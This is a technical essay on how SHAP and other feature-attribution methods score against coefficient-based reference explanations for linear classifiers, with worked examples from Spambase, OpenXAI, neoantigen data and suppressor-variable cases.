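KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by sampling, but sampling error should not explain the mismatch on Spambase. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) point out in *PolySHAP* that KernelSHAP's linear fit is imperfect when features interact, but the log-odds of a logistic regression contain no interactions. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) state in *Shapley Values* that for a linear output the estimate is exact once the design matrix has full rank, meaning that the sampled subsets are varied enough to determine every feature's share. This takes at least q − 1 subsets for q features. Spambase has 58 features by the team's count, so it needs at least 57 subsets, and 5,000 samples should be plenty.

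This is consistent with the linear regression results, where SHAP's scores were the same at every sample size the team tried. For the classifiers, however, scores rose up to 5,000 samples and then fell sharply at 7,000 on two datasets, Donors and Loan. Exact values would not change with the sample size, so some other setting must have affected the scores.

One possible explanation is a filter in the SHAP library. According to SHAP's documentation, the earlier default was to select features with a penalised regression whenever the samples covered less than 20% of all possible subsets. With 5,000 samples, that happens when a dataset has 15 or more features. The filter can set the SHAP values of weak features to zero, which would disrupt the order of the lower part of a ranking. The team doesn't mention switching it off. But the filter can't explain why the Spambase score changed so much when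 the team rescaled the data.

### What rescaling shows about the background

Rahnama and colleagues repeated the 2021 test with the numerical features scaled in two other ways. Min-max scaling makes each feature run from 0 to 1, and robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range. The models' accuracy hardly changed, but the explanation scores did. On logistic regression, SHAP averaged 0.396 with standardised features, 0.397 with min-max scaling and 0.618 with robust scaling, while LIME averaged 0.497, 0.150 and 0.315 respectively. The team suggests that the explanation methods implicitly assume something about how features are distributed.

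SHAP's scores on the six datasets without categorical features point to a simpler cause.

| Dataset | Standardised | Min-max | Robust (median at zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.244 | 0.883 | 0.967 |
| Haberman | 0.377 | 0.360 | 0.961 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.833 | 0.665 | 0.977 |
| Pima Indians | 0.856 | 0.554 | 0.985 |
| Banknote | 0.898 | 0.708 | 0.924 |
| Iris | 0.792 | 0.135 | 0.736 |

Neither version of the study specifies the background data, but this pattern is what one would expect from a single row of feature medians. The library's documentation suggests using a single reference row for larger problems. With a row of medians, SHAP values equal coefficient × (value − median), which matches coefficient × value only if the scaling puts the median at zero. Robust scaling does this, and five of the six datasets score above 0.92 under it. The exception, Iris, has three classes, and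 the log-odds of one class against the other two may not be exactly linear.

Spambase is an especially good example. Suppose a word has an average frequency of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a coefficient of 1.5 after standardisation. In an email without the word, the standardised value is (0 − 0.2)/0.5 = −0.4, so the reference score is −0.6. If most emails lack the word, its median frequency is also zero, so the email matches the background for this word and the SHAP value is 0. Any one email lacks most of the words, and these missing words are spread over the whole reference ranking but tied at the bottom of the SHAP ranking. Under robust and min-max scaling, a missing word keeps the value 0, so both scores are zero.

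On this reading, the SHAP values for Spambase were already about right, and rescaling changed the reference they were compared with. Rahnama and colleagues warn that a rank correlation can be low merely because many unimportant features fall in random order. That is probably not the main cause here, because the correlation over the same features was 0.967 once SHAP and the reference used the same zero point.

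### Categorical columns

The low averages in the journal version come almost entirely from datasets with categorical features. Splitting the logistic regression scores into two groups gives the following averages.

| Method | Six datasets without categorical features | Fourteen datasets with them |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Permutation importance | 0.71 | 0.03 |

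Part of the reason may be that the team did not standardise the yes/no columns. Suppose a column has a coefficient of 1 and equals 1 in 90% of rows. In those rows, its reference score is 1 but its SHAP value against the average is only 0.1. In the other 10%, its reference score is 0 and its SHAP value is −0.9. The reference therefore ranks the column high in the rows where SHAP, by absolute value, ranks it low.

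But this alone is unlikely to have brought the averages of three different methods almost exactly to zero. In the 2021 version, permutation importance averaged 0.48 on the same fourteen datasets, while its scores on the other six were identical to three decimals in both versions. The test accuracy of naive Bayes on the Insurance dataset also dropped from 0.953 to 0.07 between the versions. The team probably changed how it handled categorical columns, and an error such as listing the columns in a different order for the model and the explanation would produce averages near zero. Conclusions about SHAP from these fourteen datasets would be premature until someone has checked the code, which is public.

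This also affects the findings on what makes explanations less accurate. On the real datasets, Rahnama and colleagues found that all three methods scored lower on classifiers with more categorical features. When they converted increasing numbers of 40 numerical features into categories in a synthetic test, scores also fell for linear regression, but SHAP and LIME scores fell only slightly for logistic regression. They also found that, contrary to earlier studies, SHAP and LIME scored higher on classifiers when more pairs of features had a correlation above 0.75. This may only be because strongly correlated features were more common in the purely numerical datasets.

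### A second puzzle, in permutation importance

Permutation importance replaces a feature's value with values from other rows. In a linear model, this changes the output by an average of coefficient × (average − value), which is the exact SHAP value with the sign reversed. The test ignores signs, so permutation importance and exact SHAP should get the same score if they use the same data. Both should score close to 1 on standardised features.

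In the journal version, permutation importance scored 0.593 on the Pima Indians dataset, which has eight numerical features, while SHAP scored 0.863. Permutation importance does not use sampled subsets or a feature filter, so neither can explain its low score.

In the linear regressions, permutation importance scored above 0.99 on the four Kin8 datasets, whose features are the joint angles of a simulated robot arm and centre on zero. It scored −0.105 on Quakes, whose features are the depth, latitude and longitude of earthquakes. These results would make sense if the team had not standardised the regression data. The journal version also reports that SHAP scored only 0.075 by cosine similarity, which takes signs into account, on the linear regressions that it passed by rank correlation. Unstandardised data could explain this too, because when a feature is always positive, coefficient × value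 never changes sign, whereas the SHAP value does whenever the feature crosses its average. SHAP's pass on linear regression is therefore less solid than the average of 0.92 suggests.

### The same test with the average added back

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) ran a similar test that corrects for the zero point directly. They explained models that are sums of separate terms, most of them nonlinear. SHAP subtracts an average contribution, so they added it back to each SHAP value before comparing the result with the true term. If a term depended on several features, they compared it with the sum of those features' SHAP values. They also used KernelSHAP, with 100 background points summarising the data, and switched off the feature filter because it would have removed far too many features.

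The error measure is the cosine distance, which is 0 if the explanation and the true contributions have the same proportions and signs. On three tabular datasets on house prices, criminal justice and credit, SHAP's average error was between 0.000 and 0.003, and LIME's was between 0.062 and 0.949. Cosine distance is lenient because large contributions dominate it, and adding the same average to both sides of the comparison can hide some error. But a variant of SHAP that takes correlations into account still had errors of 0.111 and 0.209 on the house-price data after the same correction.

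SHAP did worse on a neural network for small images of handwritten digits. Each term in the network combined two pixels. SHAP's average error there was 0.049, and its worst explanation gave some contributions the wrong sign. In 2,000 synthetic models with up to 1,024 features, the errors of all methods grew with the number of features and interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no", mainly because of such models. Their results suggest that for a linear model, which has no interactions, KernelSHAP recovers the contributions almost perfectly when its values and the true contributions are measured from the same zero point. They also warn that some explanations follow the true contributions closely but with a constant offset, which distorts any ranking of the features. This may have happened to SHAP on Spambase.

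### What carries over to text

Rahnama and colleagues left text to future work. Two of the problems in their results would be more serious with a large vocabulary.

The first is sampling. The news classifier has a vocabulary of 30,000 features, and determining their SHAP values takes at least 29,999 subsets, so the 5,000 samples that were ample for 58 features are too few. Software often samples each subset together with its complement (the features left out of it). For a linear model, the second output in each pair follows from the first, so 5,000 samples determine about 2,500 features at most. Using an empty document as background makes the task much smaller, because only features that occur in the document being explained can then have nonzero SHAP values. A 500-word article contains at most 1,497 single words, pairs and triples. SHAP values for linear models can also be computed without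 sampling, and the documentation of Alibi, another Python library of explanation methods, recommends LinearSHAP over KernelSHAP wherever LinearSHAP applies.

The second problem is that SHAP and the reference can have different zero points. Analysts rarely centre TF-IDF values, since subtracting averages would fill a mostly empty table with nonzero numbers. An absent word therefore has a reference score of zero, but with an average background it has a small nonzero SHAP value. If 300 of the 30,000 features occur in an article, SHAP and the reference might rank these 300 in the same order and above all absent features. The reference would tie the other 29,700, while SHAP would order them, so Spearman's correlation over the whole vocabulary would be only 0.17. Scoring only the words in the article, or using an empty document as the background, would raise it to 1.

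## The OpenXAI benchmark, which scores SHAP against raw coefficients

Rahnama and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the feature's value, so their reference ranking differed between rows of data. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) uses the coefficients alone, so it treats the same list as the correct explanation of every prediction a logistic regression makes. Its data are tables, mostly about credit, health and criminal justice, but Bašić and colleagues used the same reference for news articles. SHAP does badly on this benchmark too, scoring worse than random guessing on one credit dataset.

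### Datasets, methods and scores

OpenXAI is an open-source package with public leaderboards. It includes seven real datasets and one synthetic dataset, each with 7 to 60 features. Agarwal and colleagues scaled the features to between 0 and 1 and trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset.

The OpenXAI benchmark compared SHAP and LIME with four methods based on the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as each feature changes. Plain gradients use this rate directly, and gradient × input multiplies it by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from a baseline to the input, and usually multiplies the result by the difference between the two.

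Six scores measure agreement with the coefficients, and an invented loan applicant can illustrate them. The model predicts the log-odds of default.

| Feature | Coefficient | Applicant's value | Coefficient × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +4 | 0.05 | +0.20 |
| Share of card limit used | +2 | 0.90 | +1.80 |
| Recent loan applications | +1 | 0.60 | +0.60 |

The two largest coefficients belong to late payments and card use, while the two largest contributions come from card use and recent applications. Only card use is in both lists, so feature agreement, or top-k overlap, is 1/2. Rank agreement is 0 because card use has a different position in each list. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both lists, and it is also 1/2. Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and the same position, so it is 0.

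The other two scores use all the features. Spearman's correlation is −0.5, and pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs ordered the same way in both lists, is 1/3. So an explanation that gave this applicant's contributions exactly would score worse than a random order.

### The results on HELOC and Adult Income

HELOC contains 9,871 applications by homeowners for a line of credit, with 23 features, and the model predicts whether the applicant will repay. Adult Income describes 45,222 people by 13 features, and the model predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The results average feature agreement over either all possible list lengths or only short ones, depending on the version.

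| Method | HELOC, short lists | HELOC, all lengths | Adult Income, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.923 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.932 | 0.869 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.582 | 0.567 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.498 | 0.496 |

Most of the difference between SHAP's two scores on HELOC, 0.586 over all list lengths and 0.195 over short lists, comes from chance. Averaged over all lengths, two random lists would overlap by about half. The short lists probably run from one feature to six, a quarter of the total, since random lists would then average 0.152, close to the random score of 0.149.

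The highest possible score also differs. Plain gradients match the coefficients perfectly in all three columns, but 0.957 is 22/23 and 0.923 is 12/13. A perfect match gets these scores for n = 23 and n = 13 when the area under the curve from list length 1 to n is divided by n.

The sign scores in the all-lengths results are harder to accept. Plain gradients score only 0.469 on HELOC and 0.138 on Adult Income, against 0.929 and 0.858 for LIME. Agarwal and colleagues report LIME's lead on signs as a finding, but a linear model's gradient has the same signs as its coefficients, so plain gradients should score perfectly. A likely cause is that the software computed the gradient for whichever class the model predicted, which reverses every sign when that is not the class the coefficients refer to. This would remove about half the score on HELOC, where the classes are balanced, and more on Adult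 Income, where they are not. In the short-list results for six other datasets, plain gradients score 1.000 on signs as well.

### Why gradients score perfectly and SHAP does not

When a feature changes, a linear model's log-odds change by the feature's coefficient times that amount, so the gradient of the log-odds is the list of coefficients. The gradient of the probability is the same list multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is positive and equal for all features, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The gradient's perfect score therefore follows from the math and would be the same for any logistic regression on any data.

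SmoothGrad also scores perfectly, because it averages many copies of this list. Integrated Gradients scores perfectly only because Agarwal and colleagues turned off its final multiplication. With that step on and a baseline of zero, its explanation of a linear model's log-odds would be each feature's coefficient times its value.

LIME's high score also depends on how it perturbs the input. The text version deletes words, and Mardaoui and Garreau showed that its scores approximate coefficient × value. In OpenXAI, LIME instead adds a little random noise to each feature and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, which approximately recovers the coefficients.

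SHAP with a background of zero gives coefficient × value, as does gradient × input, so the two methods should have nearly the same score. On the seven datasets with short-list results, their feature agreement differs by at most 0.016, even though gradient × input uses the model's gradient and SHAP only queries its output 500 times. This match is evidence that SHAP computed the contributions about correctly.

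On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of about 102,000 borrowers, SHAP scores 0.140, below the random baseline's 0.197. The scaling may be responsible. If the largest monthly income in the data is 100 times the typical one, most people's scaled income is about 0.01. Income would then need a very large coefficient to have any effect, and even then it would contribute little to most predictions. Like a rare outlet name, it would rank high by coefficient and low by SHAP.

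### The perturbation test

A defender of the benchmark could reply that it also includes a test that doesn't use coefficients, and that SHAP does poorly on that test too. The test, called Prediction Gap on Important feature perturbation (PGI), adds random noise to the features an explanation ranks highest and measures the average absolute change in the predicted probability; a larger change is better. A companion test, PGU, perturbs the remaining features, and a smaller change is better.

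For logistic regression on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, PGI is 0.058 for plain gradients and LIME, 0.033 for SHAP and gradient × input, and 0.029 for random rankings. The gap between plain gradients and SHAP is wider for some neural networks. On Adult Income, PGI is 0.230 for plain gradients, 0.068 for SHAP and 0.069 for random rankings.

But the noise has the same size for every feature, a standard deviation of σ = 0.1. In a linear model, adding it to a set of features changes the log-odds by an average absolute amount of

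σ × √(2/π) × √(sum of the squared coefficients in the set)

This formula doesn't use the features' actual values. For a single feature, the average change is about 0.08 times the absolute coefficient, or 0.32 for the applicant's late payments and 0.16 for card use. The set of k features with the largest total is always the k features with the largest absolute coefficients. The sigmoid doesn't change this, because wider variation in the log-odds also means a larger average change in the probability.

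The software flips yes/no features about 8% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues chose this rate to match the average size of the noise, so the average change is again 0.08 times the absolute coefficient. For logistic regression, the perturbation test therefore repeats the coefficient comparison and adds no independent evidence against SHAP.

Much the same holds for the neural networks, since a smooth model is nearly linear near the input, where its gradient serves as the coefficients. German Credit is an exception, with a PGI of 0.063 for SHAP and 0.056 for plain gradients, perhaps because many of its columns are yes/no. Flipping a yes/no value is a large change, and a gradient poorly predicts the effect of a large change in a nonlinear model.

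The noise can also be large. In the income example, its standard deviation of 0.1 is ten times the typical income. An explanation then scores higher for finding features that would matter under changes few people could experience.

The PGI scores in the all-lengths results are unreliable for another reason. On HELOC, plain gradients and SmoothGrad both have a perfect rank correlation with the coefficients, so the same features should be perturbed for both, yet plain gradients score 0.131 and SmoothGrad scores 0.177. The software may have picked the top features by signed rather than absolute values.

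### Which methods recover coefficients

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) explain the split between the methods in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Lakkaraju also co-authored OpenXAI.) They show that eight common explanation methods all fit a linear model to the original model's behaviour near one input, but differ in how they vary the input and measure the fit.

Methods that add continuous noise to the features, such as plain gradients, SmoothGrad and the noise-adding form of LIME, recover a linear model's coefficients. Methods that multiply the features by random factors, or switch them between their actual values and zero, recover coefficient × value. These include KernelSHAP, the original LIME, gradient × input and the usual form of Integrated Gradients. Han and colleagues confirmed this difference on 100 predictions of a linear regression for life expectancy, and found similar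 results for a logistic regression on HELOC.

They propose that a good explanation method should return the model itself when the model is linear. They therefore recommend the noise-adding methods for continuous features, and LIME or KernelSHAP for yes/no features, where a present feature has a value of 1, so its contribution equals its coefficient.

The principle is reasonable, but it doesn't show that SHAP gets a linear model wrong. As Han and colleagues note, a small change to how the second group of methods measures fit would make them return the coefficients too. For a linear model with a zero background, this amounts to dividing each SHAP value by the feature's value. The division fails only when the feature's value is zero, because the SHAP value is then zero whatever the coefficient. In text, this happens for every absent word.

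Han and colleagues also compared two perturbation tests on a neural network. When they replaced features with zero, KernelSHAP and the other methods in its group did best. When they added Gaussian noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. They conclude that the type of perturbation directly determines how well a method performs, and this applies to OpenXAI's own test.

By the "no free lunch" theorem, if a model isn't linear, a linear explanation that is accurate for one kind of change to the input must be inaccurate for some other kind. The theorem doesn't apply to an exactly linear model, whose coefficients are right everywhere. SHAP and the gradient therefore disagree about a linear model only because they report different quantities.

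### Choosing the reference for a single prediction

The coefficient is the right reference for predicting the effect of a small change. If the applicant's card use falls by 0.1, the log-odds of default fall by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, whatever the starting value. But ranking features by coefficient compares the effects of equal changes, so useful advice must also account for how much each feature can realistically change. Clearing the late payments can lower the log-odds by at most 0.20, since their value is only 0.05, while reducing card use from 0.90 to 0.50 lowers the log-odds by 0.80.

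The contribution is the right reference for explaining a prediction already made, because contributions and the intercept add up to the log-odds and coefficients do not. US credit law, for example, requires lenders who refuse an application to state the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines how lenders choose those reasons. The official guidance gives two example methods, both of which pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants at or just above the passing score.

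For a linear scoring model, this shortfall equals the SHAP value computed with those applicants as background, except for the sign. If the average values of the three features are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.30, the applicant's SHAP values are −0.20 for late payments, +0.80 for card use and +0.30 for recent applications. A notice based on these values would list card use first, while one based on coefficients would list late payments first, even though this applicant has fewer than average. The coefficient-based notice would also give the same reasons to everyone the lender refused.

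Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a related procedure that uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's log-odds and those of an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. The notices are also supposed to help people improve their applications, so the effect of a change matters too.

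They argue more broadly that a list of feature scores can be interpreted in more than one way. One reader may take it as a prediction of how the output would change, another as a ranking of importance. Tests of faithfulness (how accurately an explanation describes the model) can therefore give different results and each be valid for a different use.

Similarly, a reader who wants to know why the classifier labeled a news article reliable needs the contributions, because a list of the largest coefficients would include "tass" even if the article never mentioned it. But an auditor needs the coefficients to find out how the model would respond to words that aren't in the article, and SHAP with an empty background can't provide them.

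### Criticism and later use

In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) used OpenXAI to test a new explanation method. They object that the benchmark uses the same ideal explanation for every input, and that this favours gradients and LIME over SHAP. The algebra supports this objection for the logistic regressions.

Other papers treat the benchmark as a standard. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) lists it among the current toolkits for evaluating explanations, though it warns against using faithfulness as the only criterion. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) used the benchmark's reference as ground truth to validate another way of scoring explanations. They note that such references exist only in very limited scenarios, but they don't mention that this one favours methods that return coefficients. A score validated against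 it may favour those methods too.

Another benchmark, *BEExAI* (2024), ranks the methods differently. In its tests, a sampling version of SHAP did especially well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure how the model's output changes when an explanation's top features are removed or are the only ones kept. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because BEExAI used neural networks and boosted decision trees, but the contrast fits Han and colleagues' finding that which method performs best depends on the perturbation.

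It is just as easy to design a test that SHAP can't fail. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that checks whether an explanation's values add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for a baseline. SHAP and other methods built to satisfy this condition pass automatically, just as plain gradients match a linear model's coefficients.

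## When removing a feature gives a different answer from both rankings

A classifier can "rely on" a word in at least three senses. The word may have a large coefficient, so that changing its value would move the log-odds a long way. It may contribute a lot to the log-odds of actual documents. Or accuracy on new documents may fall if someone removes the word and retrains the model. The tests described so far compare coefficients with contributions, both of which come from a single fitted model. A removal test adds a second model, trained without the word, which may do just as well using other words.

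### A feature with most of the SHAP value and no effect on accuracy

The clearest example uses cancer data rather than text. González (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, trained models to predict which neoantigens provoke an immune response. Neoantigens are mutated protein fragments (peptides) found only on tumour cells. Of the 199 in the dataset, 129 provoked a response. The seven features are the peptide's length, three descriptions of where the mutation lies, the type of tumour, the gene the peptide comes from, and the HLA allele, which is the variant of the molecule that displays the peptide to immune cells. The software gives each of the 31 alleles and 173 genes its own yes/no column, much as a bag of words gives each word a column.

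González compared the balanced accuracy of twelve families of models on peptides held out of training. Balanced accuracy is the fraction of each class predicted correctly, averaged over the two classes, and its chance level is 0.5.

| Features used | Average of twelve families | Logistic regression | Linear discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.719 | 0.728 | 0.760 |
| Without gene | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.713 |
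| Without gene and HLA | 0.629 | 0.652 | 0.649 |
| HLA only | 0.686 | 0.684 | 0.681 |

Without the gene, six families did better, five did worse and one did the same. Linear discriminant analysis, another linear classifier, had the largest drop, but that drop was less than half the standard deviation across its five test sets. Removing HLA as well lowered the accuracy of all twelve families. González never removed HLA while keeping the gene, so we don't know whether the gene could have made up for some of the loss.

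SHAP gave the opposite ranking for the five families that fit a separate weight for each gene: logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis, a third linear classifier, a support vector machine and a small neural network. In these models, the gene accounted for 68.7% to 81.7% of the total averaged SHAP importance, and HLA for 8.4% to 14.3%. In the six families based on decision trees, the gene accounted for at most 3.7%, and HLA for 36.9% to 59.7%.

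### How 173 genes fit 199 peptides

Only three of the 173 genes occur in more than two peptides, and 153 occur in just one. A model with a weight per gene can reduce its training error by giving such a gene a positive weight if its one peptide provoked a response and a negative weight if it didn't. These weights are useless for a peptide from a gene that wasn't in the training data.

González computed SHAP values for predictions on the same 199 peptides the model was trained on, so the memorised weights contributed fully to those values. The removal test measured accuracy on peptides the model had not seen, where most of those weights had no effect. Decision trees have less opportunity to memorise genes. The single-tree model, for example, had to keep at least five peptides on each side of every split, and only one gene occurs in that many peptides.

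Scaling probably made memorising easier. González standardised the features for the five families, apparently including the yes/no columns. A gene that occurs in one of 199 peptides then has a value of about 14 for that peptide, so a coefficient of 0.05 adds 0.70 to the log-odds. The penalty on large coefficients has little effect on a coefficient that small.

González tested this explanation by shuffling the genes among the peptides, which keeps all 173 categories but breaks any link with the immune response. After retraining, the shuffled gene column received about the same share of SHAP importance as the real one in four of the five model families. The ratio of the real share to the shuffled share was 1.00 for logistic regression and between 0.98 and 1.04 for the other three. It was 1.45 for the support vector machine, but the shuffled runs of that model varied implausibly little, and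 González draws no conclusion from them.

SHAP described the fitted models correctly here, although the paper presents this as a case where SHAP can fail. The models' outputs for these peptides did depend mainly on the gene, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the gene helps to predict immune responses.

The shuffling control can miss a useful feature. HLA passed it in the tree-based models, where its SHAP share on real data averaged three times its share on shuffled data. In the models with a weight per gene, the average ratio for HLA was only 1.03, although removing HLA made every one less accurate. One reason may be that González shuffled gene, HLA and tumour type together and compared shares of a total. If a memorised gene column takes 70% of the total in both runs, HLA's share can't differ much between them. A ratio near 1 therefore means that the SHAP share is no evidence that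 the feature carries useful information, but the feature may still be useful.

Like the genes, a word that occurs in two or three training documents can receive a weight that fits only those documents, and a classifier with 30,000 features and 13,000 training articles can easily overfit in this way. But an outlet name that occurs in 1% of those articles appears in 130 of them, so its coefficient is based on much better evidence.

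The difference lies in how the two studies counted features. González treated the gene as one feature, so its importance combined the effects of 173 rare columns. If those columns had been listed separately, they could not have averaged more than 0.6% of the total importance each, and most would have disappeared from a chart, as the outlet names did. Grouping the outlet names would make them visible, but a group of many rare words can also score highly just because the model has memorised them, so a grouped score needs to be compared with one from shuffled data.

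### Duplicate features

Removal can also make an important clue look unimportant. Suppose "tass" and "tass the" always occur together and have the same TF-IDF value. The model's predictions depend only on the sum of their two coefficients. Suppose that sum is 6. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 36 if one feature has all the weight and 18 if each has a coefficient of 3, so it splits the weight equally. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 6 either way, and in practice it tends to keep one feature of such a group and drop the others.

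A third word with a coefficient of 4 would rank below "tass" if "tass" had all the weight, but above both features after an even split. Each feature's SHAP values are proportional to its coefficient, so the split can change the SHAP ranking too.

If an analyst removes "tass the" and retrains the model, the coefficient of "tass" rises to nearly 6 and the accuracy hardly changes. The same happens if the analyst removes "tass" instead. The analyst has to remove both to see how much the model relied on the clue. In the news classifier the two features overlap only partly, since "tass the" occurs only where "the" follows the name. Such redundancy would also explain why Verma's classifier lost so little when it could no longer use the name "Reuters".

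### Filling in absent features

How SHAP fills in the features it withholds determines whether it divides credit between duplicates, as in the earlier example of "Hong" and "Kong". Suppose an article's values for "tass" and "tass the" are both 0.10 above average.

| | "tass", all weight on "tass" | "tass the", all weight on "tass" | "tass", even split | "tass the", even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
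| Coefficient | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| SHAP value, filled in independently | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SHAP value, filled in by correlation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The independent version divides the credit between the two features according to their coefficients. In the correlation-aware version, "tass" and "tass the" can each be inferred from the other, so whichever comes first in the ordering moves the expected log-odds by the full 0.60 and the other adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 0.30, however the model divides the weight. If the correlation is 0.8, the features have equal variance and the model puts all the weight on "tass", then "tass" gets 0.36 and "tass the" gets 0.24, assuming the expected value of one feature is a linear function of the other.

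*True to the Model or True to the Data?* shows this difference in health records from 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. It did not use body mass index. The independent version of SHAP gave body mass index a value of zero, but the correlation-aware version gave it a nonzero value because it correlates with the features the model did use.

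The paper argues that which version of SHAP to use depends on the purpose. In one experiment with a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults, the researchers set each applicant's features to their averages one at a time, in the order of their SHAP values. The order from the independent version lowered the predicted log-odds of default much more. This result is certain for a linear model, because setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly the independent SHAP value.

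In another experiment, the goal was to learn about the data. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso. Ranking genes by correlation-aware SHAP recovered more of the 40, because it assigned importance to genes the lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones. But fitting an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, and using independent SHAP worked about as well. This took seconds, while estimating the correlation-aware values took six hours.

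The correlation-aware version could help an auditor who has deleted the outlet names from a news classifier and wants to know whether the model still recognises outlets by other words. If the explanation includes the deleted names, they receive credit to the extent that they correlate with the words the model now uses.

### Suppressor variables

A word can have a large coefficient, a large contribution and a large effect on accuracy when removed, and still be unrelated to the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Suppose "officials" is more common in reliable news and also in political articles, while "senate" is a sign of political articles only, which make up half of each class. Let class and topic each be +1 or −1, and let the values be

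officials = class + topic
senate = topic

Subtracting the value of "senate" from the value of "officials" gives the class, so a linear model with coefficients of +1 for "officials" and −1 for "senate" is always right. With "officials" alone, the model would be right 75% of the time, because the value is zero in half of the articles and predictions for those are no better than chance. With "senate" alone, it would be right 50% of the time, the same as chance. Yet the two words have coefficients of equal size and the same averaged SHAP importance, 1.

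Haufe and colleagues used a two-feature example of this kind in 2014 to argue that even linear models are hard to interpret. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) built a test on the same principle in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They trained logistic regressions on synthetic images, knowing which pixels were related to the label and which only helped to cancel out a distracting pattern. Most of the explanation methods they tried, including SHAP and LIME, could not distinguish the two kinds of pixel.

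They propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. For linear models, one measure that meets this requirement is the covariance of each feature with the model's output. In the example, it is 1 for "officials" and 0 for "senate". But this measure also gives a nonzero score to words the model doesn't use if they correlate with its output, so it can't replace the coefficients or SHAP as a description of the model.

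SHAP's listing of "senate" is correct as a description of what the model computes, but a reader may wrongly conclude from the negative sign that unreliable outlets write more about the Senate. In a medical example from Wilming and colleagues, a model uses a patient's sex only to correct the baseline of a blood marker, and a doctor wrongly infers that sex affects the risk of the disease. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that explanation methods don't distinguish suppressors from confounders, which do correlate with the label but may stop doing so in new data. An auditor of a news classifier would want to remove a confounder such as an outlet's name, but removing a suppressor would only make the model worse. Some of the function words in the news classifier may be suppressors that correct for an article's style or subject, but Bašić and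 colleagues did not test this.

### The argument from logical relevance

A more fundamental objection is that SHAP can assign importance to a feature that has no bearing on a prediction and none to the feature that determines it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a model of two yes/no features.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
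|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 because feature 1 is 1, whatever the value of feature 2. The average output over the four inputs is 0.75. Learning feature 1 first raises the expected output by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1. Learning it after feature 2 lowers the expected output by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. The SHAP value of feature 1 is the average of these two changes, which is zero. Feature 2 raises the expected output by 0.5 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

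Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. By this definition, only feature 1 is relevant. They conclude that SHAP misleads people and that the most significant findings in publications that build on it need to be reassessed. They keep the Shapley formula but redefine v(S) as 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same line of research, also attributes the problem to the usual choice of v(S), not to Shapley values themselves.

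A defender of SHAP can reply that the numbers in the example correctly measure something different. They divide the difference between this output and the average output, and knowing feature 2 does change the output one should expect. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues more generally against abandoning a method because it misleads in some scenario, and points out that SHAP values for a linear model match the coefficients as one would expect. Some empirical support comes from Chowdhury's *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026), which found that SHAP's rankings for a logistic regression and three other models corresponded to how far each feature was sufficient to produce the outcome.

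The reply is convincing for linear models because the example depends on an interaction. Feature 2 matters only when feature 1 is zero, whereas in a linear model a feature with a nonzero coefficient affects the log-odds regardless of the other features' values. SHAP can still conflict with logical relevance if relevance is judged only by the predicted class. For example, a model with three yes/no features might have log-odds of 5x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3.5. The class is positive whenever x₁ is 1 and negative whenever it is 0, so x₂ and x₃ are logically irrelevant. But when x₁ is 1, they together raise the probability of the positive class from 0.82 to 0.97, so the credit they receive from SHAP is correct.

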